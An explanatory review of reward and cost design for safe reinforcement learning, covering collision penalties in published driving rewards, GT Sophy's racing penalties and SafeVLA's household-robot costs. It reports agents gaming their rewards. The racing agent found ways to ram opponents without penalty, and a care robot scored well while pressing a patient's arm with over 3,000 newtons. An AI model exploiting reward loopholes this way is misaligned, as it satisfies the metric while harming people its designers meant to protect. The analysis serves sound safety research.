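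Adding constraints can also prevent training from finding a good policy even when one exists. Huang and colleagues first used two constraints, on energy and the symmetry of the robot's gait, then added three more, on collisions between parts of the robot's own body, foot speed on contact and foot clearance. They set the new limits at the values that the policy with two constraints had already reached, so at least one policy came close to meeting all five. But training with five constraints produced much shorter episodes and never met the limit on self-collision. Huang and colleagues suggest that the costs differed too much in size and that the robot's observations made self-collisions hard to predict. Setting a separate limit for each of three severity levels would turn even the original two constraints into six.

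## Published driving rewards: what a collision was worth

Huang and colleagues could choose an energy limit in joules because they knew how much energy ordinary walking used. Researchers who train self-driving cars usually put safety in the reward instead, by subtracting points for a collision. Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021) worked out what such penalties imply in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*. They reviewed 19 papers on reinforcement learning for driving and examined 10 of the reward functions in detail. For nine of the 10, they had to ask the papers' authors for missing information, such as the length of a time step or the events that end an episode. They then applied eight "sanity checks", most of which don't require training an agent.

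### A crash halfway or a parked car

One check compares a car that drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination with a car that never leaves its parking space. Knox and colleagues assume that everyone concerned would prefer the parked car, so it should have the higher return. In a 2024 lecture, *How to Specify Aligned Reinforcement Learning Problems*, Knox gives a small example of a reward function that fails this check. The car that crashes earns 1 point for each of four steps of progress and loses 1 point for the crash, for a total of 3, while the parked car's total is 0.

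Knox and colleagues could not apply the check to one of the 10 reward functions because collisions appeared to be impossible in its simulation. Seven of the other nine gave the crash a higher return than the parked car. Five of these seven came from work in CARLA, a city driving simulator.

| Task | Points lost for the collision | Crash halfway | Parked | Trip completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CARLA's original driving task (2017) | 0.00002 | 501 | 0 | 1,003 |
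| City driving with turn commands (2018) | 100 | 16,900 | 0 | 36,000 |
| Racing game (2018) | 0 | 532,980 | 0 | 1,065,960 |
| Roundabout (2019) | 10 | 601.5 | −50 | 1,225 |
| Motorway (2019) | 10 | 673.9 | 0 | 1,357.9 |
| City driving with a motion planner (2020) | 50 | 174.8 | −3,711.2 | 549.6 |
| City driving with traffic lights (2020) | 1 | 599 | 25 | 1,200 |

A car that takes ten steps per second soon earns back a collision penalty of 10 or 100. On the roundabout, the car gains 4.9 points per step at its best speed, so the penalty equals the reward from about a fifth of a second of driving. In CARLA's original task, the car earns 1 point per metre, and 0.02 millimetres of progress make up for a collision with maximum damage. To pass the check, the roundabout penalty would have to exceed 660 points, and the penalty in the task with turn commands would have to rise from 100 to more than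 17,000.

These returns depend on assumptions about speed and about trip length, which Knox and colleagues usually set at 1 km. The assumptions would have to be badly wrong to change the result. With turn commands, for example, the parked car has the higher return only on trips shorter than about 60 metres. Knox and colleagues say that real-world safety standards should not apply to the racing game, where nobody gets hurt.

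In the seven results in the table, crashing scores higher than staying parked because the car keeps the points it earned on the way. Abouelazm, Michel and Zöllner (2024), in *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning*, attribute the problem to penalties for waiting, since a car stuck behind an obstacle may lose more points by waiting than by driving into it. That can happen, but it doesn't explain these results. In five of them, the parked car lost no points. In the other two, the crash had a positive return, so it would still have scored higher if waiting had carried no penalty.

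All nine reward functions gave a completed trip a higher return than a crash, so a car that could drive safely would have no reason to crash. The flaw matters when the car has to decide whether to set off and might not be able to finish the trip safely, for instance in fog.

### From penalty points to kilometres per collision

A reward function can rank a completed trip above staying parked, and staying parked above a crash, and still encourage far too much risk. In another example from the lecture, these outcomes are worth 10, 0 and −50. A car that crashes on one trip in ten then has an expected return of 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 50 = 4, compared with 0 for staying parked.

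To measure how much risk a reward function encourages, Knox and colleagues calculate its *indifference point*. This is the probability *p* of completing the trip at which driving and staying parked have the same expected return:

$$G(\text{idle})=p\,G(\text{success})+(1-p)\,G(\text{crash})$$

*G* is the return of a trajectory, without discounting. At the indifference point, the car completes *p*/(1 − *p*) trips for every crash, and the trip that ends in the crash covers half the distance. The distance driven per collision is therefore

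$$\text{km per collision}=\left(\frac{p}{1-p}+0.5\right)\times\text{trip length in km}$$

Take a 10 km trip with a return of 100 for success, 0 for staying parked and −100 for a crash. The two sides are equal at *p* = 0.5, which means one completed trip per crash and 15 km per collision. An agent that maximises this return will drive whenever it can do better than one collision per 15 km. With the other two values fixed, a designer who wants a stricter standard has to lower the return of the crash:

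| Return of the crash | Completed trips per crash | Km per collision |
|---|---|---|
| −100 | 1 | 15 |
| −20,000 | 200 | about 2,000 |
| −1 million | 10,000 | about 100,000 |
| −10 million | 100,000 | about 1 million |

Scaling all three returns by the same factor doesn't change the standard, but a penalty for staying parked does. If the parked car loses 50 points for running out of time and the crash is worth −100, the standard falls from 15 km per collision to 8.3 km.

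Only two of the nine published functions scored the crash below the parked car. One was for a task in which a car crosses an intersection. The car earns 1 point for getting across, and loses 10 for a collision and 0.01 for each time step. The indifference point is 0.8349, or about five successful crossings per crash. Since a crossing is about 20 metres long, that amounts to 0.11 km per collision. If a motionless car did not lose 1 point over 20 seconds, the figure would be 0.26 km.

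The other reward function, from a system called LeTS-Drive, trained a car to drive through crowds and penalised collisions more at higher speeds. If the car crashes at its average speed of about 1.4 metres per second, the function's indifference point is 0.9617, or 1.02 km per collision.

Knox and colleagues compared these distances with rates of police-reported collisions among US drivers. Drivers aged 16 and 17 drove the fewest kilometres per collision of any age group. They multiplied that group's risk by 37 to estimate the rate for a drunk driver of the same age. LeTS-Drive's function, the stricter of the two, would still favour driving for a car that crashed 2,000 times as often as this drunk teenager. All nine functions would favour driving even at a collision rate higher than the drunk teenager's.

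The comparison is rough, as Knox and colleagues acknowledge. Police reports leave out many minor bumps, and a kilometre of intersections or crowds contains more hazards than a kilometre of ordinary road. But these differences would have to account for a factor of 2,000 to explain the gap. For the 10 km trip in the table, the crash return would have to be about −20,000 just to match the drunk teenager's rate of roughly one collision per 2,000 km.

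### Pricing a collision in money

The calculation shows what a penalty implies, but a designer still has to decide how many completed trips a crash should outweigh. Knox and colleagues suggest expressing every outcome in money, so that the designer can add them up without choosing weights. Some prices already exist, such as the $11.6 million that the US Department of Transportation used in 2020 as the value of a statistical life, which converts a small reduction in the risk of death into dollars. If a completed 10 km trip is worth $10 and staying parked is worth nothing, driving breaks even at about one fatal crash per 1.16 million completed trips, or 11.6 million km.

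Pricing each harm separately also produces a graded penalty. A dent that costs $1,000 to repair would outweigh 100 trips, and a death would outweigh more than a million trips. But a reward function that subtracts both a collision penalty and repair costs counts damage to the car twice. To avoid this, Knox and colleagues suggest separating harm to people, harm to other objects and repairs to the car. Other outcomes are hard to price. Breaking a traffic law may lead to a fine, a day in court or time in prison, and these have no obvious common unit.

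### Learning to stay parked

One argument for small penalties is that a large one may teach the agent not to drive. An untrained agent crashes often. If it crashes on one trip in ten and a completed trip is worth 100, driving is better than staying parked only if the return of a crash is above −900. With a crash return of −10 million, driving is better only if the agent completes more than about 100,000 trips per crash. The agent may so learn to stay parked, which is the right choice for such a poor driver, but then it gets no practice and never improves.

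Knox and colleagues reply that a penalty suited to a beginner becomes too lenient as the agent's driving improves. The true reward function defines the task, so it should not depend on how well the agent currently drives. To get the agent moving under a realistic penalty, they propose either starting training from a policy that already drives well enough, or starting with a small collision weight and gradually raising it to its true value. Raising the weight is a temporary form of shaping, because once the weight reaches its true value, the optimal policy is the one the designer wanted.

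In the 10 km example, a good starting policy would probably not be enough by itself. Even an agent that crashes only once in 1,000 trips would earn a higher return by staying parked if the return of a crash were below −99,900. The designer could lower the crash return as the agent improves, from −500 when it crashes on one trip in ten to −50,000 when it crashes on one in 1,000, and eventually to −10 million. Driving would then earn a higher return than staying parked throughout training.

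Like the Lagrangian method, this schedule changes a penalty weight during training. But a Lagrange multiplier can fall again once the agent meets its limit, whereas this weight rises to a value the designer chose in advance. Knox and colleagues did not test the idea, and they list learning under a realistic collision penalty as future work. The energy-saving humanoid BRUCE offers some indirect support, since it learned to walk while the weight on energy was still small. But reducing energy use is a much milder demand than driving a million kilometres without a collision.

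Even a penalty of the right size may not have its full effect in training. In his lecture, Knox warns that some learning algorithms *clip* rewards, replacing any value outside a fixed range with the nearest limit. If the range is −1 to 1, a collision penalty of 1,000,000 becomes a penalty of 1, the same size as a reward of 1 for reaching the destination. If staying parked earns 0, the agent then needs to complete only about one trip per crash for driving to match staying parked, instead of about a million.

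Discounting also weakens the penalty. A 10 km trip at 60 km/h takes ten minutes, so a crash halfway comes after 3,000 steps of 0.1 seconds. With a discount factor of 0.99, a penalty of 10 million is then worth less than a millionth of a point at the start of the trip, too little to deter the car from setting off if the first few metres earn any reward. The discounted penalty grows as the crash approaches, so the car still has a reason to brake. Discounting does little to help an agent early in training that crashes within seconds of setting off, because the penalty is barely discounted.

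### Rewards for driving style

Besides small collision penalties, reward shaping was a common flaw. Of the 19 papers, 13 clearly used it, and another two arguably did. Some reward functions encouraged cars to stay in the centre of the lane, steer straight, overtake other vehicles or keep their distance from them, and others penalised changing lanes or having the turn signal on. These may be good habits in general, but each can be wrong in some situations. A penalty for changing lanes, for instance, discourages a car from moving away from a pedestrian who is behaving unpredictably.

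In the racing-game paper, three of the four reward functions gave fewer points for speed as the car moved away from the centre of the track. The authors reported that the car always tried to stay in the centre and so did not take the best line.

Real costs can also conflict with each other. A penalty for fuel use discourages acceleration, even when accelerating would avoid a collision. Knox and colleagues see an important difference between this and giving up safety to stay in the centre of the lane, because people want to save fuel but don't value being in the centre for its own sake. If the weights are right, the cost of fuel is negligible next to that of a collision, and any trade between the two improves the overall result.

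Eight of the 13 papers were among the 10 that Knox and colleagues studied in detail. None of the eight separated its shaping terms from the true reward, and none discussed whether shaping had changed the optimal policy. Potential-based shaping would have guaranteed, at least in theory, that the optimal policy stayed the same. Knox and colleagues recommend writing the true reward function first, adding any shaping as a separate function and reporting both returns. If the shaped return rises during training while the true return falls, the designer can see that the agent is learning the wrong thing.

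### Tuning the reward until the car drives

Eight research groups told Knox and colleagues how they had designed their reward functions, and all eight had used trial and error. They wrote a weighted sum, trained an agent, watched it drive, and adjusted the weights or terms until they were satisfied. This process catches obvious failures, such as a car that drives in circles to collect points for progress. It may also help explain the small collision penalties, because a designer whose car won't move can fix that by lowering the penalty and may never raise it again.

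Knox and colleagues object that a reward function tuned this way may suit only the algorithm and training time it was tuned with. Booth, Knox and colleagues, in *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, tested this in a small grid world. An agent has to eat as often as possible, but it can eat only when it isn't thirsty, and the food and water are in different corners. The reward function is four numbers, one for each combination of hungry or not and thirsty or not.

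They trained agents on 5,196 such functions and ranked the functions by how often the agents ate. When they changed the discount factor from 0.99 to 0.8, the new ranking was almost unrelated to the old one (a rank correlation of 0.07, where 1 means identical rankings).

Booth and colleagues then asked 30 people with training or research experience in reinforcement learning, mostly PhD students, to design a reward function for this task. In the hardest layouts, 53% of the submitted functions had an optimal policy that performed worse than the designer intended. Of the 22 participants who tried several functions and submitted one that worked in at least the easiest layout, 15 had earlier discarded a function that did much better with at least one of three standard algorithms. Booth and colleagues count this as overfitting, though the criterion is fairly easy to meet because one algorithm out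 of three is enough. The study also covers only one simple task.

The participants' explanations are more informative about driving rewards. Most (83%) ranked the four states from best to worst and assigned numbers to match, without working out how the numbers would add up. One gave 1 for being neither hungry nor thirsty, 0.3 for being only hungry, −0.35 for being only thirsty and −1 for being both. The ranking seems reasonable, but the best policy under these rewards is to stay at the water and drink forever, remaining hungry and collecting 0.3 per step. A penalty of 10 for a crash at a roundabout, alongside a reward of about 5 per step, involves the same mistake. The penalty is larger than the reward for any single step of driving, but the designer has not added up the steps.

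### Later uses of the tests

*Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (2025) later turned the comparison of trajectories into a score, the *Trajectory Alignment Coefficient*, which measures how well a reward function's ranking agrees with a person's. If there are no ties, the score is the number of pairs of trajectories ranked the same way minus the number ranked differently, divided by the total number of pairs. A reward function that ranks 12 of 15 pairs the same way as the person scores (12 − 3)/15 = 0.6.

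Muslimani, Du and colleagues (2026), in *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts*, tested whether the score helps designers. Eleven practitioners tuned eight reward weights for a simulated lunar lander to match an expert's preferences between pairs of landings. All could see the return of each landing, and six also saw the score. Agents trained on these six people's final reward functions landed on the pad in 63% of attempts, compared with 20% for the other five. With such small groups, the true difference could be much smaller (the standard errors are 18 and 20 percentage points). Tuning was still laborious with the score, taking an average of 44 adjustments instead of 50, so Muslimani and colleagues also developed a way to learn a reward function directly from people's preferences.

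A reward function can score perfectly on comparisons of single trajectories and still favor reckless driving. If a completed trip is worth 100, staying parked 0 and a crash −1, all three pairs are in the right order. Yet for a 10 km trip, driving has the same expected reward as staying parked when there is one collision per 5.1 km. To detect this, a designer has to include gambles among the comparisons, such as staying parked against driving with a one-in-a-thousand chance of a crash. The 2025 definition allows such gambles because it compares probability distributions over trajectories, but the lunar lander study compared individual landings.

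Programs that write reward functions have the same problem. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) compares systems that automate trial and error by having a language model propose a reward function, train an agent on it and revise it based on the results. One system, CARD, saves training time by first checking whether a proposed function ranks successful trajectories above failed ones. All nine driving functions would pass this check, because each gave a completed trip a higher return than a crash. The check would find the seven that failed only if it also included the parked car.

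An agent could also score well on a benchmark's own reward and still behave unacceptably. In one simulated care task, a robot was trained on one of the automatically written rewards to scratch a patient's itch. It scored well on the task's standard reward, but at one point it pressed on the patient's arm with more than 3,000 newtons, roughly the weight of 300 kilograms.

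## Racing and road simulators: penalties that grow with speed and fault

LeTS-Drive, one of the driving systems that Knox and colleagues examined, penalised fast collisions more than slow ones. Sony AI's racing agent, Gran Turismo Sophy (GT Sophy), combined speed-based collision penalties with others that depended on who was at fault. Wurman, Barrett and colleagues (2022) describe how they trained it for a PlayStation game in *Outracing champion Gran Turismo drivers with deep reinforcement learning*. In 2021, four copies of the agent raced twice against four of the world's best players.

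Human judges, called stewards, penalise drivers in these races for unfair contact. The rules are vague. Stewards tolerate small accidental bumps and consider how a contact affected the cars involved. The game signalled to the agent when it had touched another car, but not whether the contact deserved a penalty.

### What GT Sophy lost points for

The agent earned reward for progress along the track and for gaining ground on nearby opponents. It lost the same amount for losing ground, so it couldn't collect points by repeatedly falling back and overtaking. Ten times a second, the reward function also subtracted the following penalties, each multiplied by a hand-tuned weight:

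| Penalty | Amount before weighting | Grows with speed? | Depends on fault? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaving the track | Time off the track × speed² (× speed on the Sarthe track) | Yes | No |
| Touching a wall | Time in contact × speed² | Yes | No |
| Tyre slip (not on Sarthe) | Slip ratio, capped at 1, × slip angle, added over four tyres | Not directly | No |
| Any contact with another car | 1 | No | No |
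| Hitting a car in front | Square of the difference between the two cars' velocities | Yes, with relative speed | Partly: the agent must be behind |
| Unsporting collision (Sarthe only) | 1 | No | Yes, by a rule of thumb |

A collision was "unsporting" if the agent hit a car from behind or sideswiped it on a straight. In a bend, every collision counted as unsporting unless an opponent hit the agent from behind. The penalties added up, so hitting the car in front on a straight at Sarthe incurred all three collision penalties.

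The penalty per second for sliding along a wall was 16 times as large at 200 km/h as at 50 km/h. On Sarthe, where cars exceed 300 km/h, the designers made the off-track penalty proportional to speed instead of squared speed, to avoid extreme values. Speed multiplied by time is distance, so the total penalty for a shortcut of a given length was the same at 100 km/h as at 300 km/h. With squared speed, it would have been three times as large at 300 km/h. A designer who wants to penalise fast shortcuts more should therefore calculate the total penalty for a shortcut as well as the penalty per second.

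During training, the largest squared-speed penalties also destabilized the network that estimates future reward, so Wurman and colleagues capped the size of its updates.

The off-track penalty made agents faster and kept them on the track more often. On the Maggiore track, agents trained with it averaged 114.47 seconds per lap and stayed within the track limits on 98% of laps, compared with 115.07 seconds and 90% for agents trained without it. Agents received no progress reward while off the track, so the penalty presumably worked partly as shaping, by steering them away from shortcuts that earned nothing.

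### Too timid, too aggressive, then too timid again

The first version of the racing agent that Sony AI tested against skilled players received a fixed penalty for any collision. *Don’t Cross That Line! How Our AI Agent Learned Sportsmanship* (2022) reports that the agent sometimes braked near opponents or gave way to them. It lost points even for collisions that others caused, so it had a reason to avoid cars that might hit it. To demonstrate the effect, the researchers trained an agent with very large collision penalties. It pulled over, waited for the other cars to pass and then drove alone.

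The researchers next tried to penalise only the collisions that the agent caused. They had too few labelled examples to train a program to assign blame, so they wrote rules by hand after talking to stewards. Under every version of the rules, the agent found ways to hit opponents without incurring a penalty. Just over a week before the first race, in July 2021, it was pushing other cars out of the way and blocking too aggressively. Test drivers warned that stewards would disqualify such an agent.

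The collision penalties in the table fixed this. A small penalty for any contact closed the loopholes, because every collision now reduced the agent's reward. Larger penalties for specific kinds of collision discouraged clear misconduct without making the agent avoid all contact. On Sarthe, Wurman and colleagues found that raising the any-contact penalty made the agent very timid, so they added the penalty for unsporting collisions instead.

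GT Sophy lost in July by 70 points to 86. It was narrowly ahead after two races but lost the last one, on Sarthe, where points counted double. Michael Spranger of Sony AI told Digital Trends that the agent had been too timid. In their replies in Nature's *Peer Review File*, the researchers describe how it slowed down and moved over to let a human driver pass.

GT Sophy won the rematch in October by 104 points to 52. The obvious way to cure timidity would have been to lower the collision penalties, but Sony AI's *The Race to Turn a World-class AI into a World Champion* (2022) attributes the improvement mainly to other changes:

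- **Practice at catching up.** The July agent slowed down when an opponent was 40 to 80 metres ahead, a situation it had rarely met in training. It relied too much on an input that indicated only whether any car was within 75 metres. The team removed that input and added practice at these distances.
- **Better opponents.** The cars it trained against could not catch up once it had passed them, so it never learned to respond to a driver who fought back. The team trained stronger opponents.
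- **A single policy.** In July, the agent switched between one policy for driving alone and another for traffic. One car spun off after switching in the middle of a bend. The October agent used a single policy for both.

Wurman and colleagues also mention small changes to the rewards but don't specify them, so the penalties may have contributed. Still, an agent can be timid because it lacks practice, and lowering the penalty might then only make it more reckless.

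A separate experiment supports this explanation. Sony AI trained five agents against each of three groups of opponents. Agents that trained only against the game's built-in drivers later caused many collisions. Those that trained against aggressive opponents learned to keep away from other cars and became uncompetitive. Training against a mixture of built-in drivers and well-behaved trained agents produced the best results for both collisions and competitiveness.

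The agents' October victory doesn't seem to reflect cleaner driving. In July, the agents received two penalties and one warning for collisions over the whole event, while the humans received one penalty. In October, the agents received two contact penalties on Sarthe alone, while the humans received one penalty and two warnings. These numbers are too small to establish a trend. The racing agents were also far from typical of what their reward function produced, because a committee chose them from thousands of saved policies, partly on the advice of test drivers, and the team used a separate policy for the crowded start on Sarthe.

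### Four penalties for road driving

Designers of road simulators face similar choices. Abouelazm and colleagues describe the first three forms below and attribute the speed-based one to LeTS-Drive. The fourth comes from *Deep Reinforcement-Learning-Based Driving Policy for Autonomous Road Vehicles* by Makantasis, Kontorinaki and Nikolos (2019), who trained a simulated car to drive on motorways.

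| Form | Reward term | When it applies |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed | −*x* | On collision |
| Speed-based | −*x*(*v*² + 0.5) | On collision |
| Time to collision | −1/TTC | When TTC is below a threshold |
| Smooth field | −*e*<sup>−(δ − δ₀)</sup> | Whenever another vehicle is in the same lane |

Here *x* is a positive number that the designer chooses, *v* is the car's speed, TTC is the time until a collision if neither vehicle changes speed, δ is the distance to the other vehicle and δ₀ is the minimum safe distance.

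For the two collision penalties, suppose the fixed penalty is 100 and the speed-based one has *x* = 1:

| Speed at impact | Fixed penalty | *v*² | *v*² + 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 m/s | 100 | 25 | 25.5 |
| 20 m/s | 100 | 400 | 400.5 |
| Ratio | 1 | 16 | 15.7 |

A slow driving style might have a 2% chance per trip of a collision at 5 metres per second, and a fast style a 1% chance of a collision at 20 metres per second. Under the fixed penalty, the slow style loses an average of 2 points per trip and the fast style loses 1, so the penalty favours driving fast. If the penalty equals the squared speed, the slow style loses an average of 0.5 points and the fast style loses 4, so the penalty favours driving slowly.

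The two penalties also differ once a collision is unavoidable. Braking from 20 to 5 metres per second before the impact doesn't reduce the fixed penalty, and it may even lose the agent points if it earns reward for progress. The same braking reduces a penalty based on squared speed by 375 points. But squared speed also makes 16 collisions at 5 metres per second no worse than one at 20. It adds very little for the gentlest collisions, so the added 0.5 ensures that even a collision at almost zero speed incurs some penalty.

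The designer must also decide which speed the penalty depends on. LeTS-Drive's formula uses the car's own speed, so a stationary car hit by another vehicle at 20 metres per second loses only 0.5 points, however bad the damage. A car travelling at 20 that nudges one travelling at 19 in the same direction loses 400.5. GT Sophy's penalty for hitting a car in front uses relative speed, which would give 1 for the nudge. Relative speed is the better guide to damage, but a car's own speed is weak evidence of fault, since a stationary car seldom causes the collision. Some simulators calculate the damage directly, but Abouelazm and colleagues warn that this is extremely difficult for real collisions.

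### Penalties that apply before the collision

Both collision penalties apply only when the car hits something, so a near miss scores the same as passing at a safe distance. A penalty based on time to collision gives the agent an earlier signal. With a threshold of 3 seconds, a car approaching a stationary obstacle starts losing points 15 metres away at 5 metres per second and 60 metres away at 20 metres per second, which encourages it to brake in time.

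However, the total penalty for an approach doesn't depend on speed. At a constant closing speed, TTC falls by one second every second. A car that approaches until TTC is 0.5 seconds and then swerves away accumulates a penalty of ln(3/0.5), or about 1.8, whether it was travelling at 5 or 20 metres per second. The inverse of TTC measures urgency, and the designer needs a separate collision penalty to reflect how severe the impact would be. Abouelazm and colleagues recommend combining the two. TTC also misses tailgating. A car 2 metres behind another at the same speed has an infinite TTC and receives no penalty, although it will have almost no time to react if the car in front brakes.

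The smooth field does penalise tailgating, because it depends on distance alone. If distances are in metres, the penalty is 1 at the minimum safe distance, 0.37 one metre further back and less than 0.01 five metres further back. At any given distance, the penalty is the same at 5 metres per second as at 20. A designer who wants a longer gap at higher speeds would have to make δ₀ depend on speed.

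Makantasis and colleagues treat any distance at or below the minimum, δ₀, as a collision and subtract another 20 points. They also subtract half the squared difference between the car's speed and its desired speed. They warn that if the speed term's weight is too small, the car may drive very slowly or stop. But even with a weight of only 0.5, the speed term can exceed the safety penalty because the speed difference is squared. If the desired speed is 20 metres per second, a car stuck behind a vehicle travelling at 13 loses 24.5 points per step, more than the safety penalty of 21 for following at exactly the minimum distance.

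### MetaDrive's separate cost

All these forms penalize danger through the reward. MetaDrive, a road simulator, also reports a separate cost that a designer can limit with a constraint. Its documentation page *Reward, Cost, Termination, and Step Information* lists a default cost of 1 for hitting a vehicle, a person or an object, and for leaving the road. The cost doesn't depend on speed or fault. By default, any of these events ends the episode, so an episode's total cost can't exceed 1. Limiting the average cost per episode therefore limits the share of episodes that end this way.

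The code on the same page doesn't quite match the list. The cost function for the standard environment checks whether the car has left the road or hit a vehicle or an object, but not whether it has hit a person, so as printed it would assign a cost of 0 to running over a pedestrian. A designer who relies on the list could train an agent under a constraint that omits the worst kind of collision.

MetaDrive's default rewards are no better graded. In the standard environment, a car earns 1 point per metre and loses 5 for a crash, so 5 metres of driving offset the penalty. In a second environment, which uses recorded traffic, a car loses 1 point for hitting a person, the same as for touching a solid lane line, and 5 for leaving the road. Each of these penalties replaces the reward for the step, so a car that hits a person while touching a solid line still loses only 1 point. Designers can replace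 the reward and cost functions, for example to make the cost depend on speed or on the kind of road user involved.

### Varying the weights in self-play

A designer can also train one policy on many penalty weights. Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play*, trained a driving policy for 1.6 billion simulated kilometres on roads shared with copies of itself. The reward included penalties for events such as collisions and leaving the road. Each simulated driver had its own random penalty weights, which the policy received as an input. The policy could therefore learn a range of driving styles, and the copies it met in traffic did not all behave alike. In simulated tests, it averaged 17.5 years of continuous driving between incidents.

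This approach addresses the problem that Sony AI solved by choosing training opponents by hand. The policy also had an enormous amount of practice, so it is unclear how much of the safety came from the penalties.

### Separating grading from the size of the penalty

None of these studies separates the effect of grading a penalty from the effect of its overall size. Wurman and colleagues came closest when they retrained GT Sophy without the any-contact penalty, and again without any collision penalties. Both changes made the agent notably more aggressive in races on Sarthe, and stewards and test drivers judged the results much too unsportsmanlike. But removing a penalty both lowers the total penalty and changes how it depends on speed and fault. Varying a penalty's weight in self-play doesn't isolate grading either, because it changes only the penalty's size.

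The designers' experience on Sarthe suggests that the form of the penalty matters, since raising the any-contact penalty made the agent timid and adding a fault-based one avoided this. However, Wurman and colleagues give no measurements for this comparison and don't say whether the two versions received similar total penalties per collision. Sony AI also credits better driving skills and better training opponents with making the final agent less timid than the first, even though it still had an any-contact penalty.

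A direct test would compare fixed and graded penalties that start with the same average size. Suppose that three quarters of an untrained agent's collisions happen at 5 metres per second and the rest at 20, so that the average squared speed is 118.75. One group of agents could train with a fixed penalty of 118.75 and another with a penalty equal to the squared speed. The averages would not stay equal, because agents in the second group that learned to collide only at 5 metres per second would lose just 25 points each time. The researchers would therefore have to repeat the test at several penalty sizes and compare agents that make equally good progress. If the agents with graded penalties then had fewer severe collisions, the difference would be due to the grading.

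A similar test could separate the effect of fault from the effect of penalty size. One group would receive an extra penalty for collisions it caused, and the other would receive the same extra penalty equally often, but for randomly chosen collisions. If only the second group became timid, the designers could attribute the first group's confidence to the penalty being tied to fault.

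## SafeVLA and Safe RLHF: costs for household robots and language models

In a racing game, the simulator reports when two cars touch, but danger in a kitchen is harder to detect. A robot can knock a knife off the edge of a table by bumping into the table, without ever touching the knife. A language model does harm only through what people read and what they do afterwards. Researchers at Peking University have turned both kinds of danger into costs. SafeVLA uses a test written for each household hazard, and Safe RLHF trains a neural network to predict how harmful people would judge an answer to be.

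### Five hazards in simulated homes

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *SafeVLA*, trained a *vision-language-action model*, a neural network that turns camera images and a written instruction into a robot's movements. The robot has a mobile base and an arm, and it has 600 steps to find an object in a simulated home, pick one up, or do both. Five tests check its behaviour:

| Hazard | When the robot incurs a cost |
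|---|---|
| Corner | It collides with something in a confined space |
| Blind spot | It hits an object that it saw earlier but can't see now |
| Fragile collection | It touches and disturbs something in a dense cluster of movable objects |
| Critical point | It disturbs an object in a precarious position, even indirectly |
| Dangerous equipment | It touches and disturbs an object on a list of dangerous things, such as a handsaw |

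The simulator finds precarious objects by giving every object a small push and marking those that move too far. It then puts everything back. This works only in simulation, since a real robot can't safely test every object this way.

Hand-written tests can miss unsafe behaviour. For example, a robot that drives into a sofa in plain view might incur no cost, depending on how confined a space must be to count as a corner. Zhang and colleagues looked for such gaps by having GPT-4 read records of the robots' behaviour and propose five more categories of violation, such as hitting walls and spinning on the spot. The original tests had already caught 95% to 100% of the violations in each new category.

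SafeVLA also treats the new categories as evidence that the robot's caution generalises. The robot's cost on them was 0.53 per episode, compared with 11.14 for a robot trained only to succeed at its tasks. But the original costs covered nearly all of the violations in these categories, so training had already penalised them under other names.

### Success and cost under the constraint

Each test returns 1 or 0, and the simulator adds up the results. When a hazard takes several steps to unfold, the cost is added at the last step. Zhang and colleagues started from SPOC, a model trained to imitate demonstrations. They compared their method with FLaRe, which trains the same model further for task success alone. They set the cost limit at 20% of FLaRe's cost, or about 2.3 per episode for finding an object, and used the Lagrangian method to adjust the weight on the total cost.

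The table gives the success rate and then the average cost per episode.

| Task | FLaRe | FLaRe with a fixed penalty | SafeVLA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find an object | 82.2% / 12.4 | 75.0% / 4.8 | 86.5% / 1.9 |
| Pick up an object | 91.2% / 7.1 | 91.8% / 7.5 | 92.8% / 0.4 |
| Find it and pick it up | 60.5% / 43.4 | 45.0% / 18.2 | 63.7% / 8.1 |

Zhang and colleagues report an average cost reduction of 83.58% relative to FLaRe. This is the reduction in the sum of the three costs, so the third task dominates it. The success rate rose by about 3 percentage points on average, whereas constraints in Safety Gym usually lowered the reward. The difference is possibly because a robot stuck against a door both incurs costs and fails its task. FLaRe's costly episodes were more likely to end in failure. The researchers tried several fixed penalty weights, and none that met the limit matched the adaptive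 weight's success rate.

The constraint's effect depended on what the robot encountered in training. When Zhang and colleagues trained the robot in one-room homes without the special hazards, its cost on the object-finding task was 5.0 instead of 1.9, and its success rate fell to 64.5%.

### What equal costs left out

The five hazards carry no severity weights, so bumping a door in a corner costs as much as knocking a knife to the floor. Zhang and colleagues chose this scheme for clarity. They argue that severity depends on context, since broken glassware in a laboratory matters more than a dropped cup at home, and they leave severity weights to future work. Their argument is a good reason not to use the same weights everywhere. But equal costs are weights too, as on the two routes past the vase and the person. The average costs per episode were:

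| Hazard | SPOC | FLaRe | SafeVLA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corner | 7.451 | 7.790 | 0.535 |
| Blind spot | 5.050 | 3.730 | 1.090 |
| Fragile collection | 0.208 | 0.250 | 0.025 |
| Critical point | 0.350 | 0.220 | 0.055 |
| Dangerous equipment | 0.218 | 0.020 | 0.065 |

The consistent improvement that Zhang and colleagues describe across all five hazards holds relative to SPOC but not FLaRe, because SafeVLA's robot touched dangerous equipment about three times as often as FLaRe's. The numbers are small. If they come from the 200 test episodes for finding an object, as the totals suggest, FLaRe had 4 such contacts and SafeVLA had 13, and a single robot stuck against a stove could account for the difference.

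Even so, equal costs did little to discourage these contacts during training, because they made up only 0.2% of FLaRe's total cost. If each contact had cost 50, they would have contributed 3.25 to SafeVLA's total, which alone exceeds the limit of 2.3, so the algorithm would have had to reduce them.

SafeVLA reports that the worst episode's cost fell to a thirty-fifth of FLaRe's and calls this a reduction in severity. Since every violation costs 1, the lower cost means that the worst episode had fewer violations, but it doesn't show whether the remaining ones were minor or serious.

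### Unfamiliar homes and instructions

Zhang and colleagues then changed the colours, lighting and materials in the homes, separately and together. The average cost of finding an object rose from 1.9 to between 2.5 and 3.2, so the robot exceeded its limit of 2.3 in all four conditions. New colours alone raised the cost of picking up an object from 0.4 to 1.8, and the cost of the combined task from 8.1 or 9.0 (the paper gives both figures) to 15.3. These costs are still far below FLaRe's in familiar homes. But a robot that meets a limit in training may exceed it elsewhere, so a designer who needs the limit to hold should leave a margin.

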